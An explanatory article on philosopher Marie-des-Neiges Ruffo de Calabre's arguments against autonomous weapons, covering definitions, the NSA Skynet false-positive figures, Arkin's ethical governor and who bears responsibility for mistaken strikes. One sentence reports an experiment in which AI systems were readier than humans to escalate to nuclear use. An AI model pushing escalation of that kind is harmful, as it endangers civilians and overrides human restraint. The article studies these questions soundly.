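# Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre on autonomous weapons and military robots

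## Who is Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre, and how was her book on killer robots received?

Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre (born 1987) is a Belgian philosopher at the University of Namur. She works on the ethics of war, especially autonomous weapons, which can select a target and fire at it without a human decision at that moment. Campaigners call them killer robots, and French writers use the acronym SALA, for *systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*. Ruffo accepts most military uses of artificial intelligence, such as software that helps to steer a vehicle, read terrain, suggest a strategy or defend a network, and she thinks some of these uses make civilians safer. But she holds that a machine must never both choose a human target and fire.

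### Career and writings

Ruffo received a joint doctorate from the universities of Namur and Paris-Sorbonne on 19 January 2016. Her thesis, *Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots* (2016), concerns the ethical problems of replacing humans with robots and takes autonomous weapons as its case. The philosophers Jean-Michel Besnier and Dominique Lambert supervised it. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who writes on the ethics of AI, presided over the jury, which included philosophers, a specialist in criminal law and a robotics engineer. Library catalogues list her as "Ruffo de Bonneval de la Fare des Comtes de Sinopoli de Calabre", but she signs her articles Ruffo de Calabre or Ruffo.

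*Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots* is Ruffo's longest work, at 381 leaves, sixteen of them bibliography. It begins with an inventory of existing military robots and the software that was making them more autonomous, up to 2014 according to the French abstract and 2015 according to the English one. Ruffo then asks whether a robot can be a moral agent, what technical, legal and ethical obstacles a builder of such an agent would meet in the armed forces, and how more autonomous robots would affect the pursuit of victory and military ethics. She writes that neither soldiers nor machines are infallible and asks what this implies for the project of building moral robots, but the abstract does not give her answer.

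In 2017 the thesis won one of the scientific prizes of the Institut des hautes études de défense nationale (IHEDN), the French state institute for advanced defence studies. By the time of her 2020 article she held postdoctoral and associate posts, the first at the Catholic University of Lille and the second at the research centre of Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, where the French army trains its officers. She also taught at Namur and at the Institut catholique de Paris, and sat on the complaints commission of the European chapter of the International Society for Military Ethics. At Namur she belongs to the philosophy group ESPHIN and to CRIDS, a centre for research on information, law and society. She therefore works in partly military and partly legal settings, and her colleagues include people who would have to apply her rules.

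CRIDS published her next text on the subject, *La robotisation de la guerre et la décision militaire* (2017), a chapter of about thirty pages in a volume on artificial intelligence and law. Its subtitle mentions both effectiveness and ethics. Her book *Itinéraire d'un robot tueur* followed in 2018, and newspapers usually introduce her as its author.

The collective volume *Robotisation des armées* (2020), by Ceulemans, Dewyn and colleagues, came next, with Ruffo and her former supervisor Lambert among its five authors. Its title has caused some confusion because Ruffo had cited it in advance as *Robotisation militaire*, due from the Paris publisher Economica in 2019. General Benoît Royal, whose book on the ethics of the French soldier Ruffo quotes elsewhere, wrote the preface. *Robotisation des armées* starts from the remotely piloted drone, which took the soldier away from the battlefield,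 and argues that autonomous weapons now threaten to take away the soldier's choice as well. It examines how far just war theory and the law of armed conflict will have to adapt.

Ruffo answers that question firmly in *Avons-nous le choix d'utiliser l'IA en temps de guerre* ("Do we have a choice about using AI in wartime", 2020), a twelve-page article for the French journal *Cahiers de la sécurité et de la justice*. She argues that new technologies can threaten ethical principles in new ways but will never change them, and that military doctrine must conform to those principles. She begins with the saying that all is fair in love and war, then discusses automation, drones, machine learning and large data sets, followed by responsibility, targeted killing and nuclear command. She concludes that AI is not *mala in se* (evil in itself), provided that it is not used for autonomous firing. The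 article cites a newspaper report of 16 September 2019, so it describes the technology as of about that time.

Ruffo's 2026 views come from an interview with Claire Legros, published in *Le Monde* on 27 March (Legros 2026, *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA*). The use of AI to pick targets in Iran and Gaza prompted the interview, in which Ruffo applies the general principles she set out six years earlier to a war in progress. Her position on the firing of weapons has not changed.

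### *Itinéraire d'un robot tueur*

Ruffo de Calabre's *Itinéraire d'un robot tueur* ("Itinerary of a Killer Robot") was published by Le Pommier in 2018. According to the back cover, a robot and a human challenge each other, and whichever proves the better will replace the other in war. To decide, they travel to consult philosophers, lawyers and soldiers who work on the question. The publisher's description leaves out which of them proves the better fighter.

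The contest between human and robot draws on Ruffo's thesis, which also compared the failings of soldiers with those of robots. This format gives the robot's advocates a hearing, since the human has to win the post by argument. It also turns an academic survey of opinions into a story. The book, part of a series of essays, has 195 small-format pages and is about half the length of the thesis. It is evidently meant for readers outside the university, though Ruffo kept the notes and an index of names.

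The book's stated aim goes beyond weapons. According to a line on the cover, people could once ask what computers were not yet able to do, but the urgent task today is to define what machines ought not to do. Le Pommier presents the killer robot as emblematic of a wider change in which robots take over from humanity "its tasks, its decisions and its duties". War serves as the test because delegating a decision to a program there is a matter of life and death. These descriptions establish the book's question and form, but not which arguments Ruffo gives to the robot and which to the human, or how she weighs them. It would be a mistake to assume that the book reaches the same conclusions as the later 2020 article.

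Searches by title and in the press found no reviews of the book, though a specialist journal may have published one. On 25 March 2019, *Le Monde* ran a portrait of Ruffo de Calabre by the journalist Catherine Vincent, under a headline that plays on philosophy and matters of life and death. Her speaker page for KIKK, a Belgian festival of digital culture, reproduces a passage from the portrait. The passage, which is entirely about her thesis, introduces her as a young philosopher who chose "one of the most martial subjects of all", then mentions the Sorbonne, the thesis's 400 pages and the IHEDN prize.

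Ruffo spoke at the KIKK festival that same year. In her talk, given in French, she asked whether AI is the real name of the Terminator. The announced questions were whether autonomous weapons already exist, what ethical position to take on technologies that serve war, and how AI would change armaments, firing decisions and nuclear launches. The article she published the following year has similar themes. The invitation shows that organisers outside the university thought her subject would draw an audience, but it is not evidence of the book's quality.

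Scholarly use of the book is hard to document. *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a 2026 report by master's students at the École de guerre économique in Paris, lists it in the bibliography. The students also quote a sentence of Ruffo's on responsibility for technology, but they give no source, so it is unclear whether it comes from the book, a lecture or an interview. They cite her with approval but do not discuss her argument.

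Amnesty International's Belgian section reissued the *Le Monde* interview in April 2026, with an introduction on how AI-assisted strikes affect civilians. Legros mentions the book once, as a credential, before the conversation turns to current wars. The reissue suggests that a human rights organisation found Ruffo's arguments useful eight years after the book came out. The closest thing to an expert assessment of her research is still the IHEDN prize, which the institute awarded to her thesis a year before the book came out.

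### The vocabulary of her argument

Ruffo de Calabre writes within the just war tradition, a body of ethical thought about when a state may start a war, how it may fight it and how it should end it. One of the tradition's rules is that war must be a last resort, so a government that attacks while diplomacy still has a fair chance does wrong even if its grievance is real. International humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought, makes some of the same rules legally binding, so courts can punish violations. Ruffo de Calabre holds that the ethics comes first and the law follows from it. Her example is the Martens clause, a passage in the preambles of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 that binds belligerents to respect "the requirements of the public conscience".

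Two principles govern conduct during the fighting, and she calls them the pillars of military ethics. One is discrimination, the duty to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and military objects. A landmine cannot do this on its own, because it reacts the same way to a child and a soldier. Armies can partly compensate by fencing off the minefield and warning the population, and the states that joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997 have given up anti-personnel mines.

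Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military aim. Ruffo distinguishes it from discrimination by the cause of the deaths. A system that kills civilians because it mistook them for fighters has violated discrimination. If the target was legitimate but the strike was so powerful that it killed many bystanders, the question is one of proportionality. She argues, for example, that the missiles drones carry should be compared with what soldiers on the ground would have done against the same target. Defenders of these missiles often compare them instead with carpet bombing by the B-17, the American heavy bomber of the Second World War, which makes a missile look restrained. Ruffo's baseline is more demanding, but it assumes that a ground operation was possible and leaves out the civilians whom such an operation might endanger.

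She also warns that a weapon could satisfy both principles and still be open to ethical objections, a point that shapes the rest of her case.

Another source of objections is justice after war, or *jus post bellum*, the part of the just war tradition that deals with settlement, accountability and lasting peace. Ruffo illustrates it with the two German settlements of the twentieth century. The terms of the Treaty of Versailles, combined with the economic crisis of 1929, fed a desire for revenge that led to a second war within twenty years. After 1945 the Allies considered the Morgenthau Plan, which would have stripped Germany of its industry and made it pay reparations, but chose the Marshall Plan of 1947, which gave reconstruction aid to the defeated as well, and the peace held. This history is compressed. The two cases also differ because of the Cold War, the occupation and the division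 of Germany, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of generosity. Ruffo's point is that soldiers and governments should judge a means of fighting partly by the peace it leaves possible.

### Do autonomous weapons already exist?

Autonomy is harder to define than any of these principles. Ruffo first distinguishes it from automation. An automatic weapon function is a fixed reaction to a trigger, as when pressure sets off a mine. An autonomous system processes data from its sensors without an operator's involvement before it responds, and its response can vary. Not all drones are autonomous weapons, and a weapon doesn't have to fly to be autonomous. A gun on a tripod would be an autonomous weapon if it classified an approaching figure as an enemy soldier and opened fire without consulting anyone.

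She is slightly inconsistent about what else the term requires. At one point in her 2020 article, a system need only be able to fire autonomously to count as an autonomous weapon. Elsewhere she requires that it do both the targeting and the firing. A missile launcher that receives its target from an officer and then picks the moment to fire by itself would qualify under the first definition but not the second. Only the second matches the limit she defends.

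States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, but the EGE students reported in mid-2026 that there was still no fully agreed international definition. Ruffo names three systems whose status depends on which definition states eventually adopt: the Phalanx, the Harpy and the SGR-A1.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun turret that warships use against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at targets faster than a crew could react, so it seems to fully meet the definition. But it normally targets objects, which is why the EGE students count it among the defensive systems that armed forces already accept. A treaty limited to weapons that target people would not cover it. Someone could also argue that it only reacts to a trigger, like a very complex mine.

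Whether the Harpy is an autonomous weapon depends on when the decision to attack has to come. This Israeli munition, which armies have had for decades, circles over an area, searches for the signal of an enemy radar and dives onto the source. A human decides to launch it and where it will search, but no human confirms the particular radar it destroys. If the launch counts as the decision to attack that radar, the Harpy is a slow missile, but if the decision has to come at the moment of the strike, it is an autonomous weapon.

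The SGR-A1, a sentry robot that Samsung developed for the border between the two Koreas, watches for people, but accounts differ on whether it can fire without an operator's approval. Even if it can, a definition has to specify whether the capacity alone counts or only its use, since an army may keep a weapon's autonomous mode switched off.

Except for the question of the SGR-A1's firing mode, these disputes are about what the word should cover, and inspecting the hardware more closely would not settle them. Governments have an interest in how the word is defined. The EGE students foresee a grey zone in which armies field increasingly autonomous systems and classify them as "under human control" to escape any future restriction. French doctrine already distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it rejects, from lethal weapons that "integrate autonomy" under human control, which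 it permits on conditions. Whether a weapon is permitted therefore depends largely on how much human control counts as enough.

Ruffo reported in the 2020 article that some people denied that any system in use on a battlefield could both target and fire without a human, while others were building the components. Her example was ALX Systems, a Belgian company whose drones could recognise human beings in live video and which had begun to work with General Atomics, the maker of the Predator drone. An autonomous weapon would need this ability, though recognising a person on an operator's screen is far from shooting at one. By March 2026 she was more definite. She told Legros that the lack of a definition still made it difficult to call the systems in use autonomous, but that the armed forces of the United States and Israel were certainly capable of making autonomous weapons by combining existing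 techniques. She did not say that either country had deployed one. She also argued that, whatever their degree of autonomy, AI systems generate so many targets that people have little time to tell civilians from soldiers.

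## Why does she say a machine must never decide to fire?

In *Avons-nous le choix d'utiliser l'IA en temps de guerre*, Ruffo treats AI as a family of programming techniques, each built for a precise task, so she does not consider it wrong in itself. She judges a system by how people programmed it and what they ask it to do. Software that recognises human shapes can help rescuers find survivors in a disaster area sooner, but the same software raises a different moral question if an army connects it to a gun.

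She recommends some military uses of AI. She told Legros in 2026 that armies should favour whatever improves steering and terrain recognition. She also counts ways to disable hostile AI as part of cyber defence, since people who learn to destabilise such systems also learn to build safer ones. She is more guarded about software that suggests strategies. The US army had bought Libratus, a poker-playing program that can bluff human opponents, to help with strategic decisions. She wanted officers to handle such tools with caution, even under supervision.

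She opposes letting a machine select a target and fire, but would let software propose a target if a person verifies it and decides whether to shoot. Several of her reasons concern the mistakes machines make.

### Errors, poor data and deception

For a machine, discrimination is difficult even when the images are clear. *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) gives the example of photographs in which people themselves cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war. Nobody could label those pictures correctly, so nobody could use them to train a machine. Recognition software has improved since 2018, but that does not make the pictures any easier for people to label.

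Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (2014), in *Terminator Ethics*, opposes a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, but he thinks roboticists underestimate the legal complications. A soldier may lawfully shoot a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting, and may not shoot a combatant who is wounded and out of action. A rule such as "fire at combatants, spare civilians" therefore misstates the law on both groups. Proportionality is harder still, because the harm a commander may accept depends on the military advantage of that particular strike, which in turn depends on a strategic and political situation the machine has no information about. In 2020, Ruffo herself described failures of discrimination and proportionality as hypotheses.

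She was more definite about training data. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned from games between humans, while its successor AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and learned by playing against itself. War has no complete set of rules from which a machine could generate its own training data. Armies that lack real data would have to simulate it, with no guarantee that it was reliable, and people would have to do a great deal of cleaning before data from the field could be used. Her extreme example is the political scientist Graham Allison's study of sixteen cases in which a rising power frightened an established one. By her count thirteen ended in war, so a program trained on them would choose war too, though sixteen cases are far too few to learn from.

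Machine learning can also leave people unable to reconstruct how a system reached its output. Ruffo fears that some would exploit this "black box" to hide illegal acts, on the pretext that no one has to justify a decision that can't be explained. She knows of partial remedies, such as image-recognition programs that can mark which parts of a picture determined the label, but the marks help only if somebody looks at them.

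An enemy will also try to deceive the software. In an adversarial attack, someone alters pixels so that the system misreads an image that looks normal to the naked eye. Ruffo concludes that an army that removes its human sentinel exposes itself to false inputs, hacking and even hijacking. In 2026 she added the risks of outdated data and harmful feedback loops. She also cited a King's College London experiment, published that February, in which AI systems were less reluctant than humans to use nuclear weapons as a conflict escalated. The experiment tested decisions about escalation, not target recognition, so it bears only indirectly on who should decide to fire.

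### Skynet and the arithmetic of false alarms

Ruffo's main real-world example is Skynet, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program revealed by documents Edward Snowden leaked. In wars against armed groups, the enemy wears no uniform, so an army has to gather clues about a person in advance, and that person cannot contest the accusation. Skynet did this by using machine learning to score phone users in Pakistan on how closely their calls, movements and travel resembled a terrorist's. Ruffo writes that an algorithm that refuses someone a loan is troubling enough, but a Skynet score above the threshold could amount to a death sentence.

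She sees a mathematical dilemma, because a system set to flag only terrorists will miss some of them, and one set to miss none will also flag innocent people. Published figures give an idea of how many. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), the NSA claimed a false-positive rate of 0.008% in certain instances and used the phone records of about 55 million people. At that rate, about 4,400 innocent people would be flagged (55,000,000 × 0.00008). The socialist news site WSWS (2016) took a rate of 0.18% from the NSA's slides, which gives 99,000.

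The share of innocent people on the list depends on how many real targets there were, which nobody outside the agency knows. WSWS cites estimates of 4,000 to 12,000 members for the Haqqani network, one of the largest groups the United States was fighting. Best Practice AI's *Defense & National Security*, which draws on press coverage of the slides, reports that the NSA accepted missing half of its targets at the 0.008% rate. If 4,000 of the phone users were targets, the program would flag 2,000 of them and 4,400 innocent people, so about seven in ten people on the list would be innocent. With 12,000 targets, the share falls to about four in ten. At the 0.18% rate, with 4,000 targets and half of them missed, it rises to 98%. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a page from the University of Milan, explains that terrorists are such a small minority that even a very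 low error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

The figures also show that Ruffo's dilemma is too simple, because Skynet made both kinds of error. It missed half its targets and still flagged thousands of innocent people. A better program could reduce both errors. But the published rates may be too favourable. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", and Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* attributes his criticism to a flaw in how the agency trained the algorithm.

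Skynet flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept (2015) published an NSA slide from June 2012 that showed his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number, and labelled him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. The slide also listed him as working for Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied both memberships and said that his job required him to interview key people in the region. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2015) commented that routine contact with militants is part of a reporter's work in Pakistan. A program that searches for a courier's pattern of travel and contacts will therefore also flag war correspondents who do their job well.

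Ruffo thinks the worst part is that the person who presented the case inside the NSA considered it a success for the machine. The watch-list number suggests that analysts may already have suspected Zaidan. If so, they would have seen a high score as confirmation. The mistake may therefore have begun with people, but Ruffo says the program mislabelled him and doesn't mention this possibility.

Nobody has shown that a Skynet score alone led to a strike. Grothoff and Porup's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), which Ruffo relies on, says only that the program "may" be doing so. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that the slides were several years old, that outsiders do not know what the agency did with the results, and that the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat. Skynet is therefore good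 evidence about automated selection, but it is not evidence about automated firing.

### A ratio fixed in advance

Members of Israeli intelligence told the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call that the army in Gaza had decided in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept per strike. Ruffo told Legros that such a ratio comes from a utilitarian view of war and a "cold and cynical" calculation, and that it violates proportionality.

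Her objection makes sense if the number replaces judgment. Under proportionality, the civilian harm a strike can justify depends on the target's role, the day and the alternatives. A fixed allowance permits the same harm for every strike of one type. An army could reply that a ceiling restrains its officers, who must still justify each attack beneath it. The objection therefore depends on whether the Israeli figure worked as a ceiling or as a permission, which Ruffo does not settle in her brief remark.

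People set that ratio, however, and a ban on autonomous firing would not have changed it. Ruffo's other recent example, the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, raises a similar difficulty. She cites it as a sign of what AI-assisted strikes do to civilians, but she does not say what part software played in choosing the building. Her evidence from 2026 supports a complaint about the speed and volume of targeting more than it supports her rule that a machine must never decide to fire. She considers the rule necessary but not sufficient, so she also makes demands on the people who supervise.

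### Escalation and proliferation

Some of Ruffo's reasons would hold even for a weapon that made no mistakes. She predicts that if a patrol under repeated sniper fire installs a gun that shoots back automatically, the enemy will switch to mines and grenades rather than give up. These are safer for the attacker and deadlier for the patrol. Violence would rise without bringing peace any closer. This is plausible, but she offers no data for it, and the argument would count equally against better armour or a very good human marksman.

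She expects the software for autonomous weapons to spread much faster than nuclear bombs did, because people can hack and copy a program. She points to the 2019 drone raid by Yemeni fighters on Saudi oil facilities as proof that military technology becomes cheap for others to obtain once it has passed into civilian markets. She therefore argues that states should build only weapons that respect the rules they would want their enemies to follow. She also fears that governments facing unpredictable opponents armed with AI would be tempted to strike first.

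Ganascia, who presided over her thesis jury, is sceptical of this kind of forecast. He and his co-authors were answering a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers warned both of an arms race among major powers and of autonomous weapons becoming as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs. Ganascia and his colleagues argue that the two warnings are hard to reconcile, because weapons that only rich states can afford to develop will not quickly become cheap. But they concede that some could be easy to replicate once the information technology exists, which is most of what Ruffo's argument requires.

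In her darkest scenario, a salesman praises a swarm of autonomous weapons as ecological, because it recognises humans and spares nature, and as proportionate, because it empties a city and leaves the buildings standing. The buyer only has to wait until the swarm runs out of ammunition. Ganascia and colleagues object that autonomy has no direct relation to firepower. That is true of a single weapon, but Ruffo worries that a few people could launch thousands of them if each one no longer needed a soldier. She goes too far when she adds that tireless machines could fire until they had exterminated humanity, since even the swarm in her own scenario runs out of ammunition.

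### The case for letting machines fire

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin draws the opposite conclusion from human weakness. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, rage and revenge, and a robot feels none of these. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component between the part of the robot that plans an attack and the weapon. It compares each planned shot with constraints that engineers wrote from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any shot that breaks one. In an interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, he called building such safeguards into the technology "the real responsibility question".

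Jeangène Vilmer argues more broadly that a machine has no instinct of self-preservation, so it need not use excessive force to protect itself. He adds that it does not fear prosecution and has no reason to hide evidence, and that its sensors might even deter nearby soldiers from committing crimes. He adopts what the American philosopher George Lucas calls the Arkin test, under which an army may deploy a robot once someone has shown that it obeys the law of armed conflict at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. Requiring it never to err would hold it to a standard no soldier meets. If a robot passes the test, armies would even have a duty to use it, because they owe their own troops protection from unnecessary risk. Brice Erbland, a French officer who has written on combat robots, similarly requires them to act at least as well as a human soldier.

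Jeangène Vilmer argues from an ethic of the lesser evil, in which no weapon is good but some do less harm than others. He asks why a victim's dignity should depend on whether a human or a machine fired. He says he put the question to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons on principle. By his account, Sparrow, who does not defend the bombing of Hiroshima, had to conclude that it respected its victims' dignity more than any shot by an autonomous weapon could, because humans flew the plane.

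Jeangène Vilmer also proposes using such weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and anti-aircraft batteries, and mainly at sea, under water, in the air or in space. A tank can stand in a school playground, so commanders would have to control the setting as well as the type of target. Ruffo's argument from discrimination has little force far out at sea, where there are no civilians to mistake for fighters. In 2026 she spoke of an emerging consensus among researchers in the ethics of war that autonomous weapons violate just war principles, but Jeangène Vilmer's work shows that not all of them agree.

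Jeangène Vilmer himself identifies a weak point in Arkin's proposal. The emotions that lead to some crimes also prevent others, and a machine without compassion would carry out a criminal order without question. Ganascia and colleagues add that nobody has found a way to turn discrimination and proportionality into the concrete criteria the governor would need to work.

### Can a robot be a moral agent?

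In *The robot, a stranger to ethics*, a paper for a congress in Birmingham, Ruffo (2012) says that a machine must never decide to fire. Four years later, she made this a central question of *Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots*.

She judges the robot by Aristotle's ethics and by Kant's. For Aristotle, ethics aims at a good life and requires judgment suited to the circumstances, but a robot has no life to go well, "only a period of use". For Kant, an act has moral worth if the agent does it out of duty. Thomas Powers, later one of Ganascia's co-authors, had suggested a machine that would check whether its rules could become universal laws, as Kant demands of maxims. Ruffo replies that Powers leaves out Kant's other demand, to treat humanity always as an end, and that a machine has no will that could be good.

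Her main argument is that an agent must be free to choose, and even to disobey, in order to be responsible. A robot that could escape its programming would be a moral agent, but one that behaved badly, and its owners would scrap it. If the robot were free and chose to follow its program, nobody could distinguish it from a machine that had no choice. She concludes that Arkin would at best build a "legal robot", not an ethical one, and that even legality is hard to program because laws contain gaps and contradictions that courts have to resolve.

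Part of this argument is dated, because in 2012 she described robots as choosing among answers that programmers had entered in advance, but by 2020 she was describing systems that receive a goal and find their own means. Her argument about freedom does not depend on that detail. But it is not enough to justify a prohibition, because a missile is not a moral agent either and Ruffo does not reject missiles. Jeangène Vilmer agrees that a weapon's autonomy is merely functional and infers that the human who programmed it may be the one who kills. To conclude that a machine must never decide to fire, Ruffo also needs the premise that someone able to refuse must be present when the decision is made. Her account of military duty supplies that premise, since she holds that every soldier must disobey an order to commit a crime against humanity.

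### If machines became more accurate than soldiers

If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers in the same conditions, Ruffo's argument from discrimination would lose most of its force, and the false-alarm problem would shrink with the error rate. At a tenth of Skynet's lower rate, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from 4,400 to 440. Doubts about simulated data would also fade, provided the evidence of accuracy came from real conditions.

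The objection about proportionality is harder to dismiss. Testers can count how often a machine mistakes a farmer for a fighter, because they can check who was a fighter. But informed people disagree about whether twelve civilian deaths are excessive for the destruction of a bridge, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to judge this more accurately. Hacking and deception are also still problems. A machine's average error rate does not predict how it will perform when an enemy searches for the one input that fools it. And while human sentries rarely all make the same mistake at once, a flaw in shared software could affect every copy of a machine at the same time.

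Better performance would make some of her worries worse. The more reliable a weapon is, the more others will want to copy it, and a swarm that never misses could massacre people more effectively. Losing soldiers who can refuse orders also matters more, because a machine that carries out criminal orders precisely is more dangerous than one that bungles them. Jeangène Vilmer replies that possible criminal use is no reason to ban a weapon, since criminals can misuse any weapon. That reply is weaker for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because a rifle still needs someone willing to fire it.

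Ruffo's remaining reason is that the responsible human seems to disappear. This is the first difficulty she names when she asks directly why autonomous weapons cross an ethical line, and it does not depend on error rates.

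## Who answers for a death caused by an autonomous weapon?

Ruffo thinks humans are still responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, even though investigators can't start with whoever pulled the trigger, as they could with a soldier. *Avons-nous le choix d'utiliser l'IA en temps de guerre* lists the people who made the shot possible: the engineer who wrote the software, the politician who ordered the weapons, the officers who ordered their use and the operator who switched on the autonomous mode. Responsibility seems "diluted" along this chain, but it remains, and Ruffo compares it to a stubborn dye that spreads to everything it touches.

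Dilution suggests that when more people share a fixed amount of blame, each has less of it. Ruffo prefers the image of a dye that never fades, which would mark each person fully, but in 2020 she did not say whether it marks everyone equally. She was more precise in 2026, when she told Legros that a war crime may involve a combination of responsibilities, which people must distinguish carefully so that the blame does not fall on the last links of the chain.

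She also warned against blaming the machine. A machine commits no "fault" and does not "decide" to fire, and to talk as if it did is an anthropomorphic error that gives people an excuse. Her earlier wording was less careful, since in the 2020 article she asked that an AI not "decide" alone to target and fire. Her rule still holds when this is corrected, because it forbids people to set up a weapon so that it fires at someone whom no human chose as a target.

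### A mistaken strike under three legal proposals

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to patrol a valley. The software mistakes five farmers carrying irrigation pipes for fighters carrying rocket launchers, and the drone kills them. A company had trained the software mostly on footage from deserts, where nobody carries such pipes. A military authority certified the drone, a minister bought it, a colonel ordered its use in the valley and a sergeant switched on the autonomous mode. Ruffo reviews three proposals for deciding who would be legally responsible.

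One option is to release the manufacturer from all responsibility at delivery. Ruffo's precedent is a 2011 British defence ministry document on remotely piloted aircraft. According to the document, if the practice for piloted aircraft continued, the designers would have discharged their responsibilities once the competent authorities had certified the system. Ruffo supposes that governments could extend this to autonomous weapons. The company would then owe the farmers' families nothing, even though the defect was in the software before the army received it. This is partly reasonable, because the army chose the valley and would have a strong reason to test the drone before buying it. But the company knows the most about the training footage, and it would have less reason to admit what was missing from it.

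Another proposal is to hold responsible the person who activates the autonomous mode, who in the valley is the sergeant. Arkin's "ethical governor", the software meant to block unlawful shots, includes a module that identifies whoever switched the robot on.

Such a record would help investigators. In *Tuer sans décider*, Moudden (2026) recalls a Turkish-made munition that may have hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020. A United Nations panel described it as programmed to strike without a data link to its operator, but the manufacturer denied that it chose its own targets. A weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a human is controlling it, so the public evidence cannot settle the matter, though a trustworthy log could have. But the log would show only who pressed the switch. The sergeant was following orders and knew nothing about the desert footage, so holding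 her alone liable would put the blame on the last person in the chain, as Ruffo feared. The rule would be fairer if she had activated the drone against orders.

The last proposal would make the robot itself legally responsible. Legislators would have to create a legal fiction, an "electronic personality". A 2017 report by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, leaned toward this idea. If the drone had its own insurance, the families might receive compensation without proving that anyone was negligent. But no court could punish the drone, and the company and the colonel could both blame it.

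Ruffo notes that Nathalie Nevejans, who wrote a treatise on the law and ethics of civilian robots, criticised the idea of giving robots legal personality. Didier Danet, a researcher at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, also rejects it in *Drones et « killer robots »*, his presentation on Theatrum Belli of a volume published in 2015 by the university press in Rennes. Danet argues that a robot is an object of law, not a subject, and that jurists who want to give it legal personality risk upsetting a framework that works. Ruffo's 2026 remarks rule out the idea at least for war crimes, because only human beings can be criminally responsible and be punished.

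She does not choose among the proposals. She writes that they concern only legal responsibility, not moral responsibility. Even if a statute released the company from liability, an engineer who had noticed the gap in the footage and kept quiet would still have done wrong.

### Remorse, apology and peace

Ruffo asks whether any of these arrangements would satisfy the families of people a machine killed by mistake. They might receive money, but she doubts that money is all they want when they demand justice. She thinks they also need to hear remorse and apologies, which often matter more to them psychologically than a conviction.

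She connects this need with justice after war, which requires some room for forgiveness or forgetting. "Without humans to fight," she writes, "there will be no one to make peace." In 2026 she argued that only humans can answer morally for their acts, and that this accounting is a crucial step towards a just and lasting peace. She compared military ethics to an investment, in which an army sometimes gives up freedom of action now for a larger gain later.

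Ruffo cites no evidence about what bereaved families want, and her claim about making peace is too strong, because governments negotiate peace and could still do so after a war between machines. Part of her complaint also applies to much older weapons, since many families whose relatives were killed by artillery or bombs never learned who fired, let alone received an apology.

Her image of the dye also weakens the argument. If the minister, the colonel and the engineer are all responsible, each of them can apologise to the farmers' families, but none can apologise for choosing to shoot these five people. The colonel can say he was wrong to send the drone into the valley, but he never considered the farmers. Some families might find that harder to forgive than a frightened soldier's mistake.

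### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The programmers of a weapon that learns cannot control what it later does, and the commander cannot predict it, so blaming either would be unfair. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concludes that armies must not use such weapons.

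Moudden, an information systems engineer, reaches a similar result. He argues that a weapon's engineer cannot answer for a strike that happens months later in circumstances nobody foresaw, and that the commander may honestly say he did not know which targets the weapon would select. Each can pass the blame to the next person until nobody is left. Moudden calls this a structural hole that no improvement in the code will fill. He adds that the criminal law of war works through the fear of judgment, which a program cannot feel. However, the people who deploy the program can still fear a trial.

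Ruffo and Sparrow arrive at the same prohibition from nearly opposite premises, since Sparrow finds nobody to hold responsible and Ruffo finds many people. They partly mean different things by "responsibility". Ruffo points out that the word comes from a verb meaning to answer, and people can owe an answer for a death without being to blame for it. Sparrow is concerned with whom it would be fair to blame.

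The valley case as described leaves no responsibility gap, because the company trained its software badly and somebody should have checked. But suppose the company had tested the drone on farmland and disclosed its error rate, the colonel had good reason to believe that civilians had left, and the sergeant had followed every procedure. If the drone still mistook pipes for launchers, all of them would owe the families an answer, though perhaps none would deserve punishment. Sparrow's gap is real in that case, but it is not unique to machines, because human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which no court convicts them.

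Several contributors to the Rennes volume reply that existing law is enough. Ronan Doaré's chapter deals with liability for faults and accidents, and Caroline Brandao's with the supposed legal void. Danet calls the fear of such a void inept. He points out that the articles of the French Civil Code on liability predate the motor car, yet judges had no trouble applying them to road accidents. Dividing responsibility among several parties can be complicated, but that is also true of medical errors and industrial accidents. Two other contributors, Alexandre Mayol and Julie David, propose tracing how robots are made and registering each machine, which would help a court trace a death back to the company involved.

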